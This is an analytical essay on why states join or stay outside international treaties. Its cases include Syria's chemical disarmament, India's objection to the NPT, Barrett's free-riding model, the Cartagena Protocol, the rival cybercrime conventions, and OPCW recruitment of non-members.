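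Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients, and the last of them left the country in June 2014. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, then found traces of nerve agents that Syria's declaration did not account for. In 2017 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government had used sarin that April in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Syria denied it. By the time the treaty's members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, inspectors had been saying for years that they could not regard its declaration as complete. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new authorities let inspectors return and visit suspected sites that his government had never declared.

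Forced accession therefore removed most of Syria's large arsenal but did not make its government willing to comply. It also gave inspectors a legal right to enter the country and question officials, without which the gaps might have stayed hidden. In *The Ongoing Challenge of Non-conventional Weapons in the Middle East* (2021), IEMed, a Barcelona research institute, judged that Syria's disarmament had changed security calculations in the region. But neither Egypt nor Israel has joined the chemical treaty since. Syria's cheating probably strengthened Israel's argument that a neighbour's membership does not prove compliance.

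### India's objection to unequal duties

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes a state as a nuclear power only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The five states that qualify may keep their weapons, subject to a general promise to negotiate disarmament, while every other member must forgo nuclear weapons. India first tested a device in 1974, so it could join only by disarming. Indian governments have long called the treaty discriminatory for this reason. China, which fought a border war with India in 1962 and tested its first bomb in 1964, is one of the five recognized powers.

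India belongs to the biological and chemical weapons treaties, which impose the same bans on every member. It declared a stock of chemical weapons in 1997 and finished destroying it in 2009. This record makes India's complaint about discrimination more believable than it would be if India avoided arms treaties in general.

The test ban applies the same rule to every state, but India rejected it. Kreps and Arend explain that India and Pakistan considered a universal ban unfair to states without well-developed arsenals. Equal rules can preserve existing inequalities, and American supporters of the treaty had expected it to maintain their country's lead in testing. India's objection therefore concerns both fairness and security, so equal legal treatment would only partly address it.

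### Comparing the motives of 19 states

Individual cases can't show how often security fears keep states out. Kreps and Arend compared 19 global and regional powers across four agreements of the 1990s: the test ban, the landmine treaty, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change and the agreement that created the World Trade Organization. They inferred motives from speeches and official documents. Besides membership, they examined what they call adherence, which includes following a treaty's rules, paying for its institutions and passing laws to carry it out.

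They then sorted the states into four categories by their relations with others. A "hegemon" dominates the system, "partners" mostly cooperate, "competitors" have rivalries but can still make deals, and "adversaries" have hostile relations with at least one other state. Their ratings for the test ban follow these categories closely.

| Position | States | High adherence | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
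| Hegemon (United States) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Partners, such as Japan and Germany | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Competitors (Argentina, Brazil, China, Russia) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adversaries (Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, Pakistan) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Neighbours also tended to act together. Britain and France handed in their ratifications of the test ban on the same day in April 1998. Brazil and Argentina had both pursued nuclear research in the 1970s, but in 1991 they agreed to open their nuclear sites to inspection by a joint agency and by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Brazil later ratified the test ban, and Argentina followed within months. In terms of the earlier example, years of inspections had raised each government's estimate of p before either had to decide on the test ban.

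China was concerned about the United States. It complained in 2001 that one country had explicitly refused to ratify, and it objected to using satellite evidence to start inspections because American and Russian satellites were better than its own.

Kreps and Arend built their theory from the cases it explains, so the good fit in the table is not an independent test. India and Pakistan fit the theory poorly, because both joined the chemical weapons treaty even though they were adversaries and the treaty covered weapons that one might have used against the other. Australia is another exception, because it counted as a partner but was outside Kyoto when Kreps and Arend wrote. It ratified in December 2007, within days of a change of government and with no change in its position in the world.

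Statistical evidence gives some support to the idea that security concerns affect whether states join treaties. *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons* (2023) applies survival analysis, the family of methods that includes Wang's Cox model, to the three treaties that restrict weapons such as landmines and cluster munitions. Democracies and states in regions with high ratification rates were more likely to ratify, while external insecurity prevented or delayed ratification. The study also argues that the strength of these effects depends on how much security each treaty requires a state to give up.

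More recent withdrawals from the landmine treaty fit this finding. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, citing the threat from Russia, which never joined. Their view of the danger had changed without any change in their democratic institutions or regional ties.

### Why a fifth state stays out

States can free-ride even when they are not rivals. The economist Scott Barrett studied free-riding with a model of a public good, a benefit nobody can be kept from enjoying, such as a stable climate. In the model's simplest form, each state that complies bears a cost c and gives every state, including itself, a benefit b. Since b is smaller than c, no state would comply on its own.

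States first decide whether to join. The parties then make the compliance decision that is best for them as a group, while each non-party does what is best for itself. If k parties comply, each party receives bk − c and each non-party receives bk. With b = 3 and c = 10, the payoffs are as follows.

| Complying parties | Payoff to each party | Payoff to each non-party |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
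| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 |

Three parties would lose by complying, so they would not comply. Four parties would gain 2 each, and none would leave, because the remaining three would then stop complying and the state that left would get nothing. A fifth state would gain 5 by joining but 12 by staying out while the four comply, so the stable agreement has four members. Ruhr University Bochum (2021) lecture slides on Barrett's work give the general rule that, when the cost is 1, the agreement needs the smallest whole number of members greater than 1/b. Here b is three-tenths of the cost c, so the threshold is 3.33 and the agreement needs four members.

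Economists call an agreement stable if no member can do better by leaving and no outsider can do better by joining, as *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) explains. An agreement with ten members would not be stable, because a member could do better by leaving. Each member would receive 20, but one that left would receive 27, because the other nine would still gain from complying and would continue to do so.

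In a world of 190 states, the stable agreement of four members would produce a total gain of 2,240, about 2 percent of the 106,400 that would result if every state complied.

Larger agreements can be stable, but only when they achieve little. Suppose b falls to 0.06 and c stays at 10. The threshold rises to 167 states, because each member now needs many others to make its own effort worthwhile. A treaty could keep 167 members, but the total gain to all 190 states would be about 234, roughly a tenth of what four members produced in the first example. Almost all of it would go to the 23 states outside, because each member would gain only 0.02. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, proves more generally that the number of countries able to sustain full cooperation falls as the total gains from cooperation rise.

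Barrett argues that large groups of states cannot deter free-riding by threatening to punish it later, because governments can always renegotiate. In theory, patient players who deal with one another repeatedly, as states do for decades, can sustain cooperation in groups of any size by threatening to stop cooperating. But when one state in a large group defects, carrying out that threat would hurt all the others, so they would prefer to overlook the defection, and everyone can foresee this.

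### What changes when the assumptions change

The model assumes that all states are identical, that none pays another to join and that members do not penalize outsiders through trade.

Small states have more reason to free-ride than large ones. In the model used in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy* (2022), a country joins only if the combined population of the other members is no more than twice its own. If the existing members had 100 million people between them, a country of 60 million would join and one of 40 million would not. Joining would require the smaller country to make much larger cuts per person, while the others would do only slightly more in return. Differences between states can also produce large agreements, but a 2013 study by Pavlova and de Zeeuw, summarized in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, found that this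 happens only when the members include countries that gain a lot from polluting and suffer little from pollution. Such countries contribute little to the common effort.

Side payments work only if something commits the payers to staying in the treaty. In the first example, the fifth state loses 7 by joining, because its payoff falls from 12 to 5. Its membership gives each of the other four an extra 3, or 12 in total, so they could pay it 7 and still be better off. Each would receive 5 and pay 1.75, leaving 3.25. But a payer that left would receive 12, since the remaining four states would still find it worthwhile to comply. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, draws the same lesson from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer. Payments to poor countries made joining attractive to them, but created a new problem of making sure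 that rich countries paid.

Trade penalties change the result more. In the example, once at least four others comply, a state loses 7 by joining, so any penalty above 7 would make membership the better choice. If the penalty depends on how many states impose it, it also creates a tipping point. Suppose each member's restrictions take 0.1 from an outsider. The total penalty exceeds 7 once there are 71 members, and every remaining state then wants to join. Each state's best choice now depends on what the others do, as in the assurance game. But restricting trade also hurts the members that do it, so the threat works only if outsiders believe that members would accept the loss. The Montreal Protocol's restrictions were credible, though Barrett doubted that a climate treaty's would be.

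### Which absences free-riding can explain

The free-riding model applies only where compliance is burdensome. Djibouti has no germ-weapons programme to close, so it gains almost nothing by staying outside the BWC while others comply. Free-riding poorly explains why Djibouti, Haiti and Somalia have not joined. The model also fits the Middle Eastern cases badly, because a weapons ban there benefits some states more than others, and Egypt's restraint matters far more to Israel than to Peru.

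Kyoto is a better example, because complying was expensive for some states and free for others. Kreps and Arend found that Brazil, China and India could improve their reputations by ratifying, since the protocol required no cuts from them. Russia and Ukraine could profit, because their industries had collapsed after 1990, the base year for the targets, leaving them with spare emission allowances worth perhaps $3 billion. The United States and Australia expected real losses and stayed out. An American government study estimated the unavoidable cost to the US economy at $32 billion to $62 billion in 2010.

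But the United States also objected that China and India, its likely future competitors, faced no limits. Free-riding and rivalry would both have led it to reject the treaty. The United States might not have joined even if China had accepted cuts, because the Senate had also ruled out any agreement that seriously harmed the American economy.

### Whether demanding treaties lose members

Some treaties have far more members than Barrett's model allows. Harstad notes in *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions* that environmental agreements have an average of 25 members and that more than three-quarters have over five. According to the Ruhr University slides, people in laboratory experiments don't behave as the basic public-goods model predicts. Many are "conditional cooperators", who contribute if others do. Governments may behave similarly, although, unlike students in a laboratory, they face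 voters and industries.

Large membership may also mean that treaties require little. In the 1990s the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states generally keep their treaty promises and that sanctions are rarely needed. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that compliance was high because states were "avoiding deep cooperation". They measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. A state has no reason to break a rule that requires nothing new and, by the same reasoning, little reason to stay out of a treaty made up of such rules.

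Barrett's work supports this suspicion. He points out that free-riding can persist even when every state joins, because negotiators may weaken the obligations until no state wants to leave, and all the parties then do too little. Climate treaties fit this pattern. Kyoto set binding targets for a group of rich and formerly communist countries, and the United States stayed out. The Paris Agreement lets each government choose its own target, and states ratified it unusually quickly.

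The biological and chemical weapons treaties are evidence against a simple trade-off between depth and membership. Both require members to destroy their stockpiles by a deadline, but only the chemical treaty has compulsory declarations and inspectors who check the destruction. It still has slightly more members than the biological treaty. The United States and Russia both joined it and spent decades destroying the two largest declared arsenals. Most other members had no chemical weapons, however, so the treaty required a lot from only a few. Three of the four states outside it are Egypt, Israel and North Korea, which other governments have suspected of having such weapons. How much a treaty requires of a particular state may therefore be a better predictor of whether it joins than the treaty's overall depth.

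The Montreal Protocol is a stronger counterexample, because it required most industrial economies to phase out chemicals they were using, and nearly every state is still a party. Barrett attributes the high participation to the treaty's trade restrictions. If he is right, a treaty can be both demanding and widely joined when staying out is expensive enough.

Comparing the membership of existing treaties cannot show how a treaty's duties affect which states join, because negotiators adjust the text to the states they hope to attract. They may weaken a treaty because a large state threatens to stay out, or make it stricter because they expect only willing states to join. A convincing test would have to compare similar states facing treaties whose duties differed for reasons unrelated to which states were expected to join.

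A shallow treaty with many members can be better than a deep one with few. If the cost of cutting pollution rises with the square of the cut, 100 states that each cut one unit pay 100 in total. Ten states that each cut ten units achieve the same reduction but pay 1,000. Barrett therefore favours broad, shallow agreements for problems such as climate change. Broad membership helps a weapons ban much less, because additional members with nothing to give up cannot make up for the absence of an armed rival.

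## Commercial interests and competing treaties

A state can stay outside a treaty because it objects to the rules, even if it understands them, has the staff to carry them out and faces no military rival. Canada has experienced regulators and well-staffed ministries, and it helped negotiate the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which governs trade in living genetically modified organisms. It signed the protocol in April 2001 but more than 25 years later has not ratified it. Canadian farmers export genetically modified canola, and the protocol strengthens the right of importing countries to refuse such crops.

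### What the Cartagena Protocol requires of exporters

The protocol covers "living modified organisms", which include seed, whole grain and live fish. The term excludes flour and cooking oil made from modified crops, because neither can reproduce.

The strictest procedure, called advance informed agreement, applies to organisms meant for release into the environment, such as seed for planting. Before the first shipment, the exporter or its government must notify the importing government and describe the organism and its risks. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse or ask for more information, and the exporter cannot treat silence as consent. The decision must be based on a risk assessment, which the importing government may require the exporter to pay for. The government then reports its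 decision and a summary of the assessment to an online database, the Biosafety Clearing-House, as the Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity explains.

This procedure does not cover grain for food, animal feed or processing, which makes up most of the trade. A member that approves a modified crop for such uses must report it to the database within 15 days, and other members decide under their own laws whether to let it in. Shipping documents must state that the cargo "may contain" living modified organisms. Most medicines for people are exempt.

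The most disputed clauses let a government refuse an import when scientific knowledge of the risks is incomplete. LegaCarta's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity*, an entry in a database of trade treaties, describes this as a power to ban imports even without evidence of harm. That slightly overstates the power, because the government still needs a risk assessment, though the government can count uncertainty against the product.

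### Why the large crop exporters objected

Farmers first planted genetically modified crops on a large scale in the mid-1990s, just as talks on the Cartagena Protocol were starting. The planted area grew from 1.7 million hectares in 1996 to 39.9 million in 1999, according to *Regulating biotech trade* (Falkner, 2000), a history of the negotiations. American farmers planted 72 percent of the 1999 total, according to the law article *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (2020). The United States, Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile and Uruguay negotiated together as the Miami Group.

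Falkner describes two main disagreements. Developing countries and environmental groups wanted the protocol to cover every product of genetic engineering, including processed food, while the exporters wanted it to cover only living organisms such as seeds. The exporters also wanted the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) to take precedence. The WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health requires countries to justify import restrictions scientifically. The European Union, whose voters were turning against modified food, wanted more freedom to act on uncertain risks.

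The talks broke down in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999. The American delegation held that "no deal is better than a bad one". Exporters then tried to move the subject to a forum that suited them better. Canada and Japan each proposed a WTO working group on biotechnology, and the United States asked for new WTO rules on trade in modified products. Developing countries objected, and EU governments rebuked their own trade commissioner for agreeing to a working group. The attempt ended when the WTO's Seattle meeting collapsed.

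Delegates adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000. The exporters had won a narrow scope and the lighter procedure for grain, and the EU had won the clauses on uncertainty. The preamble left the relationship with trade law unresolved, stating only that trade and environment agreements "should be mutually supportive".

Exporters in countries outside the Cartagena Protocol must still follow importers' rules. A Canadian seed company needs approval from Mexico, which is a party, because members must keep their trade with non-parties consistent with the protocol's objective. The advantage of staying out is mainly legal. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the WTO about European delays in approving modified crops, and the EU cited the protocol in its defence. The WTO panel decided in 2006 that it did not have to take the protocol into account, because some WTO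 members had not joined it, and ruled largely against the EU. If all three countries had joined, they would have found it harder to argue that the protocol's precautionary clauses did not apply to them.

### The exporters that joined and those that did not

The Biosafety Clearing-House's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol* lists 172 states and the EU as parties and 25 states as non-parties. Five of the six Miami Group members are non-parties, compared with about one in ten of the others listed. Argentina, Canada and Chile signed but did not ratify, and Australia and the United States never signed. Uruguay, the sixth member, joined in 2011.

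Weak administration explains little about why states stay outside the BWC. Six of the eight that do are parties to the Cartagena Protocol: Chad, Djibouti, Egypt, Eritrea, Somalia and Syria. Somalia acceded to the protocol in 2010, during a civil war.

Exporting modified crops does not always keep a country out of the Cartagena Protocol. Brazil joined in November 2003 and later became the world's second-largest grower of them. Because the parties decide by consensus, Brazil and New Zealand were able to block stricter labelling of grain shipments at a meeting in 2005. An exporter can therefore protect its trade from inside a treaty, although it has to accept the existing obligations. Russia's absence needs a different explanation, because Russia has banned the growing of modified crops since 2016 and has no such exports to protect.

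The United States faces an additional barrier because only parties to the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity may join the protocol. President Clinton signed the convention in 1993, and a Senate committee approved it the next year, but the full Senate never voted. To join the protocol, a president would need two-thirds of the Senate to approve the convention, either beforehand or at the same time. This is probably not the main reason the United States has stayed out, because Argentina, Australia, Canada and Chile all belong to the convention and still chose not to join the protocol. Falkner reports that American delegates still attended the negotiations as observers, and that other governments admitted them to the informal talks because the United States dominated the industry.

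In 2010, the parties adopted a Supplementary Protocol on who must respond when a modified organism causes damage. It took more than seven years to enter into force. The Biosafety Clearing-House lists 55 parties to it, fewer than a third of the main protocol's membership.

That drop fits a wider pattern. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, studied how about 160 countries responded to 220 environmental treaties between 1950 and 2000. They called a treaty "hard" if it had features such as precise obligations, monitoring or enforcement, and procedures for settling disputes. Using a statistical method close to Wang's Cox model, they found that countries were less likely to ratify hard treaties. Countries were also less likely to ratify if their constitutions required a legislative supermajority, which supports Thimm's account of the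 American Senate. But a yes-or-no measure of hardness cannot show which duties deterred governments, and negotiators may have written harder rules for problems on which states already disagreed.

### Pressure from Washington and Brussels

The quarrel over modified crops also affected countries with little stake in it. Schneider and Urpelainen (2013), in *Distributional Conflict Between Powerful States and International Treaty Ratification*, argue that when two powers disagree about a treaty, each tries to influence other countries. They expect the power that prefers existing rules, here the United States, to discourage ratification and the power that wants new ones, here the EU, to reward it. They tested this statistically by relating third countries' decisions on the protocol to their ties to the two powers and dependence on them. Countries' relationships with both powers influenced ratification.

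Schulze and Tosun (2016) found in *Rival Regulatory Regimes in International Environmental Politics* that countries that relied more on American markets for their food exports tended to be less likely to ratify the protocol, while countries that had applied to join the EU were more likely to. They suggest that the two effects may have different causes. An applicant has to adopt EU law on modified organisms anyway, so ratifying the protocol adds little, whereas a food exporter may fear losing American customers even if the US government has made no threat.

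These tendencies have clear exceptions. Mexico ratified in August 2002, among the first 50 countries to do so, although it sells most of its food exports to the United States. Iceland never ratified, although it applied for EU membership in 2009. Neither study shows that the conflict slowed ratification overall, because each compares only countries that faced the conflict and neither includes a similar treaty on which the two powers agreed. American and European pressure may have largely cancelled out. The protocol received its first 50 ratifications in less than three and a half years, so the dispute did not stop other countries from joining quickly.

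### How cybercrime came to have two treaties

In the dispute over genetically modified crops, the European Union relied on the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, while the United States, Canada and Argentina preferred existing World Trade Organization rules. On cybercrime, Russia and other states that objected to the Budapest Convention pushed for a second treaty, which became the United Nations Convention against Cybercrime.

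Council of Europe members drafted the 2001 Budapest Convention with a few invited countries, including the United States, Canada and Japan. Russia, then a member of the Council of Europe, came close to joining the convention. President Putin ordered its signature in 2005 but withdrew the order in 2008. Russia objected mainly to Article 32, which lets police in one member country obtain data stored in another if someone with lawful authority over the data agrees. The police do not need permission from the government of the country where the data is stored, and Russia regarded this as a breach of its sovereignty.

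Indian officials gave a different reason, complaining that India had played no part in writing the text. Indian security agencies also disliked the idea of sharing data with foreign police. China preferred a treaty negotiated at the United Nations, where it would have a vote from the start. All of these governments had enough lawyers to join and understood what the convention contained.

Russia initiated the push for a UN cybercrime treaty, as Propp (2026) notes in *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*. Russia circulated a draft in 2017. In December 2019 the General Assembly voted by 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, to start negotiations. The United States and EU members voted against, but they took part anyway and narrowed the text. The General Assembly adopted the treaty without a vote in December 2024.

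The UN Convention against Cybercrime requires members to outlaw acts such as hacking and online fraud, many of them similar to the offences in the Budapest Convention. It also requires members to help one another collect electronic evidence of any "serious crime", whether or not the offender used a computer. A serious crime is one that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

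Rights groups objected most strongly to this second duty. Some countries punish same-sex relationships or criticism of the government with sentences of that length, so their police could ask other members for a suspect's messages. An industry group that includes Microsoft and Meta also opposed the treaty, partly because it could expose security researchers to prosecution for testing systems without permission. The convention contains human rights safeguards, and Iran tried to remove several of them in the final negotiations but lost the votes. A government may refuse a request if it believes the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin. Critics answer that the convention doesn't require governments to refuse, and that two governments with similar views on dissent would have no reason to reject each other's requests.

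### Many signatures, three ratifications

The UN Convention against Cybercrime received 65 signatures on the day of its signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025). Help Net Security's *72 states sign first global UN Convention against Cybercrime* reports 72 by the end of the event, and Propp reports 96 by early December 2026. The Dutch Treaty Database lists thirteen signatures in a single week of September 2026, when leaders gathered for the General Assembly. The American government did not sign in Hanoi and told The Record that it "continues to review the treaty".

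The UN convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has only three, from Qatar in February 2026 and from Azerbaijan and Vietnam in April. In the spring, one academic quoted in VietnamPlus' *Hanoi Convention puts Vietnam at forefront of cybercrime fight* (2026) thought it might reach 40 by the end of the year. Another warned that smaller countries might first wait to see what the major powers did, and so far that looks like the better forecast. But a delay of 13 months is short compared with the median of 2.7 years between signature and ratification for environmental treaties.

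All three ratifying states limited what they accepted. According to the Dutch Treaty Database, each rejected the clause that lets another member take a dispute to the International Court of Justice. Qatar also declared that it would not be bound by Articles 14 to 16, which cover child sexual abuse material, the grooming of children and the sharing of intimate images without consent. It said these articles contradict Islamic law and Qatar's social values. Azerbaijan will prosecute some of the listed offences only if they cause serious harm.

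Governments deciding whether to ratify also have to guess how the treaty will change. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes proposals to add new crimes before anyone has tested the existing ones. China wants to add online gambling and the deliberate spread of false information using AI. Russia's broader draft includes extremism, public disorder and "historical content". Norway, Britain, New Zealand and the EU have urged restraint. Norway opposes creating a new offence where using a computer does not materially change the crime. Governments have also not agreed on how far rights groups may take part in the members' meetings.

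A protocol would bind only the states that joined it. But Propp regards a UN meeting planned for January 2027 as another opportunity for Russia to promote controls on information. Governments that signed despite misgivings about the text have some reason to wait for the outcome before they ratify.

### Whether a second treaty widens participation or splits it

The parties to the Budapest Convention and the signatories of the UN convention overlapped roughly as follows in the autumn of 2026.

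| Position | States, approximately | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest party, has not signed the UN convention | 40 | United States |
| Budapest party and UN signatory | 44 | Britain, Germany, Brazil, Nigeria |
| UN signatory, not a Budapest party | 50 | Russia, China, India, Vietnam |

On these figures, the UN treaty has attracted about 50 states that the Budapest Convention had not. Most of them have had two decades to seek membership of the earlier treaty, so the UN treaty probably took few members away from it.

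Membership totals can mislead, however, because a treaty on sharing evidence works between pairs of states. A French prosecutor can use it to request evidence from Brazil only if France and Brazil both belong. The 84 parties to the Budapest Convention form 3,486 such pairs. If all 94 states that had signed the UN convention also ratified it, the two treaties together would link 6,911 pairs, nearly twice as many. A single treaty with all 134 states would link 8,911. The missing 2,000 pairs each match one of the 40 Budapest-only states with one of the 50 UN-only states, and they include the United States with Russia and with China. (Some of these pairs can cooperate under other agreements.)

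The second treaty would widen participation considerably but still leave a gap where cooperation is weakest. It is not in force, and of the states that have ratified it, only Qatar and Vietnam did not already belong to the Budapest Convention.

A rival treaty can also do harm by giving undecided governments a reason to wait. The Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026) shows that eight states joined the Budapest Convention in 2024 and about seven more between January 2025 and October 2026. This slowdown is weak evidence of waiting, because few countries have been invited to join and 2024 was a busy year, which makes it a poor baseline. Several governments evidently see no conflict between the Budapest and UN conventions. Papua New Guinea signed the UN convention in Hanoi and acceded to the Budapest Convention just over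 six months later, and Kazakhstan did the same within a year.

Joining both treaties is easy because they list similar crimes and neither forbids membership of the other. It would be much harder if they imposed conflicting duties. For example, a government could not both require scientific proof of harm before restricting modified seed and allow a ban without it. Competing treaties therefore divide states most where their rules conflict, which is also where states would have found it hardest to agree on a single treaty.

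### Too strict for Britain, too lax for Germany

Sometimes no treaty wording would satisfy every state. The Council of Europe opened its convention on human rights and biomedicine for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in 1997. The convention bans heritable changes to the human genome and the creation of human embryos for research. About 30 of the Council's 46 members have ratified it.

Britain and Germany never signed the convention, for opposite reasons. It was too strict for Britain, where the law allowed scientists to create embryos for research under licence, and too permissive for Germany, which had banned embryo research altogether. Under the Nazis, German doctors had experimented on people who could not consent, and many Germans also objected that the convention permits some medical research on such people, including patients with dementia, even when it would not benefit them.

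Britain and Germany could both have joined without changing their laws. The convention lets a state make a reservation for an existing law that conflicts with it, which would have covered Britain, and lets any member give patients more protection than the text requires, which would have covered Germany. But Britain would still have accepted limits on future laws, and German critics did not want their country to endorse a standard they considered too low. Changing the text to attract one country would have made it less acceptable to the other. Italy's parliament authorized ratification in 2001, but the government never deposited the ratification document.

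### The Pandemic Agreement before signature

A dispute over one part of a treaty can also keep every state from signing it. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted a legally binding Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. The members postponed an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them. States cannot sign or ratify the agreement until they settle the annex, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains.

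Under the planned system, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would give WHO rapid access to 20 percent of the vaccines, treatments and tests they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it donated. Developing countries want firm contracts with the companies that use the material. Developed countries, several of which have large drug industries, favour anonymous access to the genetic sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would leave no record of who downloaded a sequence, so nobody could show which company owes something for it.

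The order of the negotiations matters to both sides. If a developing country promised to share its pathogens before the talks turned to vaccines, it would have little left to bargain with. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands, reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush because the stakes were so high.

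Negotiators missed their first deadline, the assembly of May 2026, and asked for up to one more year. In July they were still divided over contracts, laboratory networks and the definition of benefits, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States continue negotiations*. They met again in September and November and now aim to finish the annex for the assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Once the agreement opens for signature, it will need 60 ratifications to enter into force. The United States, home to several of the largest vaccine makers, left WHO in January 2026.

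## What has brought non-members in

If staff and money decided which treaties a poor state joins, the Biological Weapons Convention would have more members than the Chemical Weapons Convention. It is 21 years older, costs far less and has no inspectors. Yet in early 2009 the chemical treaty had 186 parties and the biological treaty 163. In November 2008, according to the BioWeapons Prevention Project, the chairman of the biological treaty's meetings wrote to 25 states that belonged to the chemical treaty but not to his. (The list in the group's own study gives 26.)

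The OPCW's *Background Paper on Universal Adherence to the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) counted 45 states outside the chemical treaty at the end of 2002, 27 of which belonged to the biological treaty. By early 2009, only about three states belonged to the biological treaty alone, since the chemical treaty had 23 more members and 26 states belonged only to it. In an extreme case, Kiribati acceded to the chemical treaty in September 2000 but did not accede to the biological treaty until May 2025.

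Lack of capacity could still explain part of the gap in membership between the two treaties. A ministry with two lawyers might have no time for the BWC after working on the chemical treaty. But that should delay joining by a few years at most, and Djibouti, which had joined the chemical treaty by early 2006, is still outside the BWC.

### What the chemical treaty had that the biological one lacked

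*Practical Steps for Accelerating BWC Universality* (Feakes, 2006) pointed to several differences between the chemical treaty and the BWC. The chemical treaty had a permanent organization, the OPCW, whose staff could pursue non-members year after year, while the BWC had no staff until late 2006. Members of the chemical treaty could get technology and assistance, and non-members faced limits on trade in certain chemicals. The chemical treaty also had a single depositary, the UN Secretary-General, while the BWC has three depositary governments.

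Summits also seem to have helped, because they give foreign ministries a date to work towards and leaders publicity for joining. The UN made special arrangements for leaders to sign and ratify treaties at its Millennium Summit in New York on 6–8 September 2000. Kiribati, Gabon and Jamaica all submitted their documents for joining the Chemical Weapons Convention on 7 or 8 September. Only nine other states did so that year.

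The OPCW's visits also have a good record. In 1999 its staff visited five states that had not yet joined: Azerbaijan, Chad, Kazakhstan, Yugoslavia and Zambia. By the end of February 2001, all except Chad had joined (80 percent), compared with 18 of the other 67 states that had been outside at the end of 1998 (27 percent). But five states is a very small sample, and the OPCW presumably chose states where it expected a welcome.

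Apart from outreach, the treaties also differed in how familiar governments were with them. By the time the chemical treaty entered into force in 1997, 165 states had signed it, so most foreign ministries had looked at the text within the previous few years. Many states outside the BWC had never considered it. The two treaties differ in too many ways for the gap in membership to prove that any one difference mattered. Changes over time within the chemical treaty are a better test.

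### The 2003 action plan

In October 2003 the OPCW's Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, adopted the *Action Plan for the Universality of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) to bring in the remaining non-members. The plan called for members to name volunteers in each region who would lobby their neighbours, and recommended that one OPCW official coordinate the work. Staff had to keep an up-to-date file on every non-member, covering its prospects of joining and any significant chemical industry. They also had to write a yearly programme of visits and workshops, set targets for new members, and report on the results. States that were ready to join could get help preparing to carry out the treaty.

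The number of states outside the Chemical Weapons Convention then fell from 40 to 19 in about two years, according to the OPCW's *Universality of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2005).

| Period | Parties at start and end | Average gain per year | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 to end of 2000 | 105 to 141 | 12 | Seminars and visits; wider trade ban from April 2000 |
| End of 2000 to end of 2002 | 141 to 147 | 3 | OPCW cut outreach because it was short of money |
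| End of 2002 to October 2003 | 147 to 154 | 9 | First conference to review the treaty |
| October 2003 to November 2005 | 154 to 175 | 10 | Action plan |
| November 2005 to early 2009 | 175 to 186 | 3 | Few states left to recruit |

The slump in membership growth in 2001 and 2002 is the best evidence that outreach matters. In those years the OPCW had no money for recruitment in its regular budget and depended on donations, which left some regions without events for more than 18 months. It had to postpone a seminar in South Korea for which Bhutan, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan, Myanmar and Tonga had already put forward candidates. Feakes blames the slower growth largely on this shortage. The states easiest to recruit had also joined by then, but that can't fully explain the slump, because growth picked up again afterwards with even fewer states left.

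But the recovery began before the plan. In December 2002, the OPCW had written to every non-member, urging it to join in time for the review conference the following spring. Membership was 151 at that conference (Kelle 2003, *The CWC After Its First Review Conference*) and reached about 154 by October. On these figures, the plan did more to sustain the faster pace than to start it.

Some accessions credited to the Chemical Weapons Convention's plan for recruiting members had other causes. Libya joined in January 2004, weeks after agreeing with the United States and Britain to give up its chemical and nuclear weapons programmes. Terrorism had also become a more urgent concern, and the Security Council adopted resolution 1540 in April 2004. But the resolution covered biological as well as chemical weapons, and membership of the Biological Weapons Convention hardly changed from about 150 in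 these years. Each treaty had roughly 40 states left to recruit. The chemical treaty, which had a staff and a plan, had brought in 24 of its remaining states by February 2006.

After the BWC's members adopted similar but weaker measures in December 2006, its membership stopped falling behind that of the chemical treaty. Both treaties gained eight members between 2006 and early 2009, though the chemical treaty by then had far fewer states left to persuade.

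Outreach of this kind is cheap. The European Union gave the OPCW €200,000 for it in 2004 and another €126,000 in 2005, less than it spent on its first programme for the BWC. Those sums exclude the salaries of the OPCW's own staff, which were probably the larger expense, so nobody can calculate the cost per accession.

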